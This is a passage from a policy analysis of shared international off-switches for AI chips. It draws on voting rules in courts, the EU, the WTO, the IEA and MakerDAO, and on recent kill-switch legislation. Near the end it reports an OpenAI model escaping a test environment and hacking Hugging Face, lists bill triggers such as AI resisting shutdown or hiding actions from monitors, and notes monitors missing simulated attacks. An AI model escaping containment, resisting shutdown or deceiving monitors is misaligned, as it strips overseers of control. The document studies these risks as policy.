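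If the chips need licences, the rule is also a supermajority rule, because a project needs signatures from 29 of forty states, or 72.5 percent. Governments are far more used to such rules, so drafters might find it easier to defend a high threshold for permission than a low threshold for shutdown.

### A hearing without a pause

The US Supreme Court's "rule of four" is the best-known submajority rule. The Court decides most cases by majority but uses a different rule to choose which ones to hear (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If four of the nine justices want to hear a case and five don't, the Court hears it, as Vermeule notes in *The Moral Force of Majority Rule*. The four still need a fifth vote to decide the case their way.

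The US Supreme Court requires four votes to hear a case but five to postpone an execution. In 1990 four justices voted to hear the case of James Edward Smith, a Texas prisoner, but no fifth justice would vote to postpone his execution, and Texas executed him before the Court could hear it. A minority that can open an inquiry into an AI project but can't pause the project would have the same problem if the training run finished before the inquiry did. This supports giving the minority the power to order a temporary shutdown and leaving the final decision to a majority.

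Ekeli proposes something similar for laws that could seriously harm future generations. One-third of a parliament could delay such a law until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it. The minority would first have to present a plausible case that the law was harmful. Its opponents would have to rebut that case, and a court could cancel the delay if it found the minority's evidence unconvincing. Ekeli expects that governments would often change a bill in advance to avoid the delay. AI developers might likewise consult worried states before starting a large run.

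Denmark has had a version of the referendum rule since 1953. One-third of its parliament can send most kinds of bill to the voters. Members have used this power only once, in 1963, when voters rejected four land laws. The rule lets the minority appeal to the voters against the majority, but twelve states would have no larger electorate to appeal to.

### Majorities that resent the minority's power

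A later majority can often reverse what a minority has done. Vermeule suggests protecting the minority's decision with other rules, or using submajority rules only for decisions that are hard to undo, such as releasing information. A shutdown is partly hard to undo, because the members can restart the chips but can't give the owner back the lost time or erase what inspectors learned.

Minorities also hesitate to use powers they have. In 2006, 42 senators voted against Samuel Alito's appointment to the Supreme Court, enough to have prevented the vote by refusing to end the debate. Vermeule gives two reasons why they didn't. The majority was implicitly threatening to change or ignore the rule, and it was winning public sympathy by demanding a simple yes-or-no vote. Twelve states that stopped a project against the wishes of 28 would face both kinds of pressure, as well as any retaliation from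 the project's owner.

The rule for counting absent members also affects how openly states behave. In *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005), Vermeule notes that when a rule requires a share of all members, a member can help defeat a proposal by staying away and giving another reason for the absence. Vermeule thinks this can be useful when it frees members from pressure by narrow interests. Only states that protect the project can use such an excuse with a signed "off" command, whereas licences make it available only to states that want to stop the project, which have more to fear from the owner.

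Two opposed minorities may both have enough votes to act. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* considers a proposed US constitutional amendment that would let a quarter of either house force Congress to vote on any new federal regulation. The most extreme conservatives might object to every regulation they disliked, and the most extreme progressives to every deregulation. Congress could face far more votes than the 50 to 100 a year expected under a rival bill limited to major rules. A majority would still decide each vote, so the main problem would be a crowded timetable, whereas if two hostile blocs used an off-switch this way, each objection would stop a data centre.

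### The European Coal and Steel Community

The 2026 proposal compares the minority's power to halt AI development with the power of the Council of the European Coal and Steel Community to restrain the Community's executive, the High Authority. The Community had strong checks, but none let a third of its governments halt anything.

Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), the High Authority had nine members who served six-year terms. No more than two could come from the same country, and none could take instructions from a government. Five votes were enough for a binding decision. Governments chose most of the members, and after the first term each government could veto candidates. But once a government had vetoed two candidates for a single vacancy, or four in a larger round of appointments, any other government could ask the Community's court to annul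 a further veto as abusive. A chip treaty could similarly let a court examine a state that repeatedly refused to sign licences.

The Council, with one minister from each of the six countries, had to consent to the most drastic measures, such as limiting production in a slump. Consent normally required four ministers, including one from a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel, which in practice meant France or West Germany. If the ministers split three to three, the proposal passed if both France and West Germany supported it. The members with the most at stake therefore had extra weight, as the United States and China would probably demand for AI chips.

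This check could stop the High Authority from acting even in a crisis. In 1959 it asked for production quotas to deal with a glut of coal, and the Council refused, with France and West Germany among the opponents. The European Commission replaced the High Authority in 1967 under the *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission*. In 1980 the Commission used the same power to impose quotas on steel, this time with the Council's consent. The quotas lasted until 1988, and companies that exceeded them had to pay fines. An international body therefore limited a major industry's output for years, which is encouraging for the proposal's central organisation. But the quotas also propped up steel prices, so many producers had reason to want them. An AI developer would gain much less from limits on its own project.

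The rule for ending quotas resembles a restart rule that favours the owner. Any one government could propose ending the quotas, and they ended unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them. If a chip treaty had the same rule, a dangerous project's own government could propose a restart, and the members would need 21 of the 40 votes to refuse.

A parliamentary Assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority, though it never did. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the Assembly's members, and was possible only during the debate on the annual report. The High Authority could punish a member state by withholding money owed to it or allowing the others to retaliate, but only with the consent of two-thirds of the Council. The organisation that the 2026 proposal takes as its model thus required four of its six governments to agree before it could penalise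 another, more than twice the share that the off-switch would require.

### European Union fines that nobody proposed

The European Union turned to reverse voting after ordinary voting failed to discipline its largest members. Countries that use the euro must normally keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of national income. In November 2003 the Commission wanted to move France and Germany a step closer to fines, but too few of the other governments voted in favor. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. If a vote on an AI project excluded only the accused member, two members with dangerous projects could likewise protect each other.

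Under a 2011 reform, a fine recommended by the European Commission stands unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority is roughly 55 percent of the voting countries, representing 65 percent of their combined population. Countries with a little over 35 percent of the population can therefore uphold a fine by doing nothing, and that share is close to the proposed off-switch's threshold.

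The rule had its main test in July 2016, when the governments agreed that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their deficits. The Commission then had to recommend a fine of up to 0.2 percent of national income. It recommended a fine of zero, and the governments accepted. By the end of 2025 no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit. Reverse voting had made a fine hard to block, but the Commission still had to propose one, and it was as reluctant as the governments had been. The 2026 proposal lets states act directly, but no state has used its right to demand a chemical weapons inspection, which suggests that states may be no more willing to act than the Commission was.

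### The one-third trigger in Article 7

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union deals with members that violate basic values such as the rule of law. One-third of the member states can start the procedure, as can the Commission or the European Parliament. With 27 members, and leaving out the accused, the votes needed from governments rise over the first three stages and fall at the last:

| Stage | Votes needed |
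|---|---|
| Propose that there is a risk of a serious breach | 9 of 26, if governments start the procedure |
| Decide that the risk exists | 21 of 26 |
| Decide that a serious and persistent breach exists | No vote against among the other 26 |
| Suspend the country's voting or other rights | A qualified majority |

Governments have never used their one-third trigger. The Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the Parliament did so against Hungary in 2018. Each country promised to veto punishment of the other, so the later stages had no chance of success. The Commission dropped the Polish case in 2024 after a change of government. By the end of 2025, the governments had questioned Hungary repeatedly but had not voted on even the first decision.

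EU states had more success withholding money. In December 2022 a qualified majority of them froze about €6.3 billion of EU funds for Hungary under a separate law that protects the Union's budget. Hungary had no veto over that decision, and the Union already held the money. The central organisation in the 2026 proposal would have similar leverage over compute at its own sites. But the off-switch is meant for chips that the organisation doesn't hold, and the European experience is less reassuring for those.

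### Trade rulings that one vote can save

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an even stronger form of reverse voting. Under the system it inherited, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every country agreed, so the loser could block it. Since 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so any one of the 166 members can prevent the rejection. The winner would have to vote against the ruling in its favor, which has never happened.

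The United States found another way to obstruct the system, by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from losing countries. The body has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. Members appoint the judges by ordinary consensus, so any member can veto an appointment. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their authority, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By December 2019 only one judge was left.

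A ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely, which gives it back the veto that the 1995 rules removed. The European Union, China and other members set up a substitute appeals process in 2020, but it binds only the countries that join it.

The same thing could happen to an off-switch. Twelve votes would be enough to order a shutdown, but the order might depend on a director, a team of inspectors, a budget or a new set of key shares. If members chose or renewed any of these by consensus, one government could disable the switch without voting against a shutdown. The treaty would need a default for each. For example, a director could stay in office until members chose a successor, and last year's budget could continue until they agreed on a new one.

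### An oil-sharing plan triggered by a number

Governments can also agree in advance on a measurement that will trigger action. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after Arab producers had cut off supplies to some of them. The treaty in the United Nations collection required each member to hold enough oil to manage for at least 60 days without imports. It also created a plan for sharing oil in an emergency, which the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), the amended version, retains:

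1. The agency's staff find that the group's oil supply has fallen, or will probably fall, by at least 7 percent.
2. A committee of members meets within 48 hours to check the figures, and has another 48 hours to report.
3. The Governing Board, on which all members sit, meets within 48 hours of that report.
4. The plan goes ahead unless a special majority of the Board votes within a further 48 hours to stop or change it.
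5. Members then have fifteen days to reduce their consumption and begin sharing oil.

The special majority is about three-quarters of the members, who must also hold 60 percent of votes weighted partly by oil consumption. Under a separate rule for a shortage that hits only one country, the Board can refuse to help only if nearly all the members agree. Like the 2026 proposal, the plan tries to prevent governments from failing to act on a danger because each would rather not get involved. The process starts from the staff's figures, so no government has to accuse another.

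In its first fifty years, the agency never activated the plan. During the Iranian revolution of 1979, the price of oil more than doubled, although the overall shortage stayed below 7 percent. Sweden asked for help under the single-country rule, but the agency didn't apply the rule. Members preferred to agree on releases from their reserves when a crisis came, as they did in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022.

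The 1974 oil plan's drafters chose a measure that missed much of the harm. As algorithms improve, a compute limit could fail in the same way. An automatic trigger would work best for facts that don't depend on a guess about capability, such as the disappearance of chips or an owner's refusal to admit inspectors. The oil plan's timetable would also need to be shortened, because its reviews can take eight days, long enough for ten thousand H100s to finish six 28-hour runs.

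### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown Module

The closest working analogue to the proposed off-switch comes from MakerDAO, a lending system that involves no governments. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reports that MakerDAO is now called Sky. It runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger kept by thousands of computers. Users deposit cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow Dai, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Holders of a second token, MKR, vote on how the system works, with one vote per token.

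A minority of MKR holders can shut down the whole Dai system through its Emergency Shutdown Module. They deposit MKR in the module, and once the deposits reach a fixed number, anyone can start the shutdown. The software then stops new borrowing, fixes the price of the collateral and lets people exchange their Dai for a share of it. No official has to carry out the shutdown, and the majority can't cancel it. The module permanently destroys the deposited MKR.

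MakerDAO's published notes from an October 2021 governance call describe the module as protection for a minority. Holders could use it if a majority forced through something without broad support, or if an attacker captured the vote. The second danger was real, since in October 2020 the developers of another project, B.Protocol, had borrowed about 13,000 MKR for the length of a single transaction and used them to help pass their own proposal.

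The original threshold for an emergency shutdown was 50,000 MKR, according to the operating manual *Emergency Shutdown*, or about 5 percent of the roughly one million tokens in existence. Holders voted on raising it in October 2021 (MakerDAO, *Raise the ESM threshold and Increase the Governance Delay*, 2021) and again in January 2022 (MakerDAO, *Raise the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, 2022). By May 2022 it had reached 100,000. MakerDAO (2022) polled holders that month on raising it to 150,000, and the increase took effect through MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022), bringing the share needed from about 5 percent to 15 percent in two and a half years.

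The main argument for a higher threshold is that tokens can be bought. Someone who had bet on a collapse could buy enough MKR to cause one. At $1,000 a token, destroying 50,000 tokens would cost $50 million, which might be worthwhile in a system holding billions of dollars. Raising the threshold to 150,000 triples the cost of the attack.

It also triples the number of tokens needed for an honest shutdown. People on the October call objected that 150,000 was a lot compared with the number of tokens then taking part in votes. Nobody knew how many tokens had been lost, and lost tokens can't count toward the threshold. Since most holders didn't vote, a minority might have needed more tokens to stop a bad decision than the majority had needed to pass it.

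The proposal behind the call was meant to compensate by giving the minority more time. It combined a 15 percent threshold with a four-day delay between a vote and the software carrying out the result. During that delay, worried holders could collect tokens and shut the system down before a harmful change took effect. An AI treaty could use the same combination for projects that need advance approval. If a large training run had to wait a few days after approval, twelve states would have time to find one another.

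### What states could learn from MakerDAO

Nobody triggered the module in its first five years. When MakerDAO closed an older version of its system in 2020, it used the ordinary vote described in its *Governance Polls*. But this is weak evidence that twelve governments would show similar restraint, because a holder who triggers the module destroys tokens and wrecks a system they have probably invested in. Twelve states could stop a rival's chips while their own kept running, and might gain from it.

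A treaty could copy part of this deterrent by requiring states to put up a deposit when they vote for a shutdown and returning it if inspectors find a violation. Similarly, MakerDAO holders who shut the system down to defeat an attack could start a new one and issue themselves replacement tokens. But a deposit large enough to deter a major power would exclude the small countries that the 2026 proposal is meant to give a voice.

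The module's upkeep offers a more direct lesson for AI chips. In March 2023 the developers discovered that a shutdown would leave voters in control of three parts of the software, so an attacker who had captured the vote could have kept that control even after the minority triggered the shutdown. The repair, MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023), itself needed approval from the voters whom the module is meant to restrain. An off-switch for AI chips would also need repeated updates, and the states with the most chips could delay them.

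The members that vote on shutdowns also set the threshold. In an AI treaty that a simple majority could amend, 21 of the 40 members could raise the trigger from 12 votes to 21 and then refuse to use it. Shielding a project would then take 21 states instead of 29. To prevent this, any change to the threshold should need 29 votes, so that any 12 states could block a change that would take away their power to order a shutdown.

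## How governments and chip makers have reacted to remote control of chips

No group of states holds an off-switch for AI chips, so the reactions so far, which have been strong, are all to remote controls with a single holder. China accused Nvidia of being able to shut down its chips from abroad. Nvidia denied this and attacked the whole idea of remote off-switches. American and British legislators have proposed switches for their own governments to use.

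### China's suspicions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, giving it less computing power than its best chips to comply with American export controls. In July 2025 the US government allowed the company to resume sales. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and submit supporting material, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

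Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives the regulator's two reasons in English. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. Both reasons were based on statements by Americans rather than findings from an H20.

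Some Americans had said similar things. In May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted chips to refuse to start without a valid licence, which Reuters described as harder to engineer. He was trying to show that controls on smuggling were practical, but evidence that a switch would be easy to add can also lead a rival to believe that the chips already have one.

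Nvidia's denial did not settle the matter. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that China required the company's processors to undergo security reviews, and attributes this to wariness of American control over the supply of advanced chips. The suspicion was also convenient for China, which wants its companies to buy chips from domestic firms such as Huawei. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government will use the possibility of a foreign switch as a reason to look for other suppliers, but weaker evidence of how much the Chinese government feared one.

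### The case against a switch

Nvidia published its reply in English and Chinese within a week of the summons and used it to urge American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking and disabling chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in switch would be a "gift to hackers" because one flaw could disable chips everywhere, and notes that Nvidia's processors are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

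Putting the switch only in specialised AI chips, as Aarne and Petrie recommend, would remove part of this objection, but states joining a treaty would still have to accept some risk of a criminal or hostile shutdown.

Nvidia presents the Clipper Chip as proof that building in access for a government weakens security. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, and government agencies kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. That failure is more relevant to an off-switch, because the owner of the chips has the strongest motive to defeat the switch. Very few people bought devices with the Clipper Chip, which supports the industry's worry about sales.

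The post also rejects a comparison with phones that their owners can lock or erase remotely. Those features are optional and the user controls them, whereas a kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The car comparison is fair, because an off-switch has to work against the owner's wishes. A treaty could at least make the switch public knowledge, unlike the secret backdoors that Nvidia also condemns.

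Daniel Castro wrote *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* in 2024 in response to RAND's offline licensing scheme and a similar plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His main concerns are cost, lost sales and sovereignty. He argues that licensing would raise the price of American chips without making them more useful to customers, and that some buyers would turn to foreign competitors, leaving American companies with less money for research.

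The hardware need not be very expensive if engineers can meet Petrie and Aarne's target of 1 or 2 percent of a data centre's cost. Lost sales are a more serious concern, because buyers in India, Europe or the Gulf might prefer a chip that nobody else could disable. Leaving the switch out would not guarantee customers' trust, though, since the H20 dispute suggests that Nvidia can lose Chinese customers over a switch it says it doesn't have. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, CNAS says countries with access to advanced chips would need to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. That would remove the competitive disadvantage only if China's chip makers took part.

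Castro's argument about sovereignty is the most awkward for American supporters of a switch. US officials have objected to Chinese drones and TikTok, and have worried that China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. Castro expects other governments, including close allies, to feel the same about chips that Washington could turn off. Supporters could reply that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than a crane. That is a reason for somebody to have a switch, but it doesn't explain why other countries should trust the United States with it.

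### The Chip Security Act

American legislation has so far concentrated on finding chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, took up the first of Foster's two aims, verifying where exported chips are, but not the second. A draft described in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, even prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

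The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that could reveal illegal diversion. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a signal from the chip or a periodic inspection of the buyer's site.

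In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes these provisions and argues that they are too weak. Rehman says inspections should be random, because an owner who can predict them can move the chips first. Rehman, who has no legal background, also thinks a year is too long and suspects that the shorter deadlines in the 2025 version were extended because of industry pressure.

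In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the safety organisation that Dan Hendrycks directs, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test a system at global scale without first deploying it. It adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips and that Nvidia has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop".

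Foster says that Nvidia went further in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said the company's representatives had answered questions about technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

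Foster co-sponsored the bill, so he has an interest in this version of events, but other evidence makes it plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Foster was describing location checks, which are much easier to build than an off-switch strong enough to resist a government, so none of this shows that Nvidia could build such a switch.

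### The bill's progress in December 2026

The bill gained momentum after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Bipartisan criticism of Huang and doubts about whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls pushed lawmakers to support a package of new restrictions, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed.

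The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and a ban of at least eighteen months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. As of 9 December, the bill still had to pass the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). It is likely to pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

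This would let the United States know where the chips are, which is part of what a selective off-switch requires. But the requirement in the March text covers only exported chips, so the large stock in American data centres would remain outside the system unless exported.

Foster is still pursuing the second aim. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to the deadman's switch in the engineering designs. How Congress treats the bill will be a better test of American attitudes than the 42-0 vote for tracking, especially if the bill applies to chips in the United States.

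### The AI Kill Switch Act

A separate American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, targets models instead of chips. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the public had learned that week that an OpenAI model had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

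The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

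The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that one of the following had happened outside testing:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
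- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own parameters.

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their consent. The action must be proportionate to the incident, and Congress receives a report. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

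The bill does not specify when a shutdown order expires or what a company must prove to restart its system. As in a licence system, the shutdown continues if nobody acts, so a wrongful one could last until the Secretary or a court ended it. A thirty-day limit would prevent such open-ended shutdowns.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with the minimum qualifying revenue of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A much larger company might consider $7.3 billion a year worth paying if it expected its AI to dominate the market. The government could also take a company that disobeyed to court. The bill needs these penalties because it relies on the developer to operate the switch, whereas a chip with an expired licence would stop on its own.

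The bill would not cover many of the projects that worry supporters of an international off-switch. It applies only after an incident, so a training run that merely looked dangerous would not qualify. A government project with no commercial revenue would be exempt. According to his office, Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People might dispute whether even the Hugging Face hack would qualify, since OpenAI could have claimed that it happened during testing.

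Developers already have some switches of their own. Axios reports that OpenAI's system alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must then pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within thirty minutes. This rule too makes stopping the default. OpenAI can easily accept it because the company controls both the switch and the agent, and can restart the agent whenever it likes.

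Using an off-switch also depends on a person or a monitoring system noticing the danger. In ten trials of Anthropic's monitoring on forty simulated attacks, twenty of the attacks were missed every time and only eight were caught every time. A minister who relied on a developer's reports might never learn of an incident that justified a shutdown order.

### President Trump and the British amendments

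Donald Trump has supported the general idea of an AI kill switch. When asked on Fox Business in April 2026 whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, he replied that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In another remark, he imagined stopping an unwanted robot with "a little gear". He didn't commit to a design or suggest sharing control with other countries in either comment.

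Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, used the first remark to argue for controls in hardware. He said that his organisation had built prototypes and that Nvidia could surely do the same at scale. Trump may not have been endorsing hardware controls, because his words fit the Kill Switch Act equally well. That bill would put his own administration in charge, which Stan calls its catch.

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cyber security bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with Sobel, published the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the group counts more than ten supporters from several parties. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

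These powers would be useful against a British data centre but would not reach AI services that British companies use from servers abroad. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports the complaint that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A country in Britain's position might want a vote on a shared off-switch to gain some influence over foreign data centres. It might equally object to giving foreign states the same influence over its own few data centres.

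### Machines that make chips

A remote switch may already exist further back in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. *Building the Pause Button*, a PauseAI campaign page, states that these machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. The claim comes from 2024 press reports that cited unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. Nobody is known to have used such a switch.

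Disabling the machines would stop production of new chips but leave existing ones running. This could slow a country's long-term build-up of AI but could not interrupt a training run already under way.

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has continued to buy the machines, so it seems to tolerate a foreign switch. There are at least two possible explanations. TSMC has no other supplier, and Taiwan may also approve of the switch's purpose, which is to deny the factories to an invader. China can't count on an American-held switch serving a purpose it approves of, and it is investing in domestic chips to try to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

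### Who would hold each switch

The controls differ in what they act on, but none of the national or company switches gives another state a formal say:

| Control | Who holds it | What it acts on | Say for other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that China suspected in the H20 | Nvidia or the US government, if it existed | Chips | None |
| Chip Security Act | US Commerce Department sets the rules | Location of exported chips; it does not stop them | None |
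| Foster's planned licences | US authorities, judging by the 2025 outline | Chips | None proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Homeland Security Secretary gives the order; the developer carries it out | Models | None |
| British amendments | A government minister | Data centres and AI systems in Britain | None |
| OpenAI's emergency brake | OpenAI | Its own AI agents | None |
| Reported switch in chipmaking machines | Apparently ASML | Machines that make chips | None known |
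| 2026 proposal, with 40 members | Any 12 member states | AI chips | One vote each |

### What might change if states shared the switch

In the H20 dispute, China objected to an off-switch that it had not agreed to, that it would have had no part in controlling, and that could not have stopped American chips. A treaty could change all of these conditions, so the dispute does not prove that China would reject every off-switch.

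How far shared control would reassure China depends on how many states must agree to a shutdown. If twelve of forty states were enough, the United States and eleven allies could stop China's chips without asking anyone else, and China might see little difference between that and an American switch. Under unanimity, or Aarne and Petrie's rule that a licence from any one major state is enough, China could protect its own chips, and most of its objection to foreign control would disappear. However, it could also protect a dangerous project. The H20 dispute therefore suggests that China would object to a minority trigger, but it is less informative about the alternatives.

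States would also still distrust the manufacturer under a different voting rule. If China accepted a treaty and installed American chips with a shared off-switch, it would still have to worry that Nvidia or the US government had secretly kept a copy of the signing key, which no inspection of the chips could reveal. China might insist on making its own chips with an off-switch that other treaty members could inspect, but those members would then worry that China had left itself a way around it.

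The United States has given fewer signs of how it would react if other states could control its chips remotely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously for a bill to track chips abroad, and its chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as a way of "winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). This shows support for an advantage over China, but little about whether legislators would accept equal limits on the United States. The American complaints about cranes and cars suggest that the United States would be hostile to giving foreign states a vote over its data centres.

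The domestic bills are somewhat encouraging because they show that politicians from opposing parties can agree that a government should be able to stop a dangerous AI system. If the bills became law, developers would have to practise shutting down their systems, and officials would have to decide what evidence justified a shutdown. But in each case the government would be acting within its own territory, under its own courts, so support for these bills does not necessarily mean support for giving twelve other governments the same power.

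No government appears to have taken an official position on an off-switch that several states control. The Future of Life Institute notes that heads of state issued a joint statement in September 2026, but its title, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, refers to models, not chips. There also seems to be no published survey on the subject. A useful survey would have to ask people both whether their country should help control a switch over foreign chips and whether foreign countries should help control one over theirs, since many might agree only to the first.
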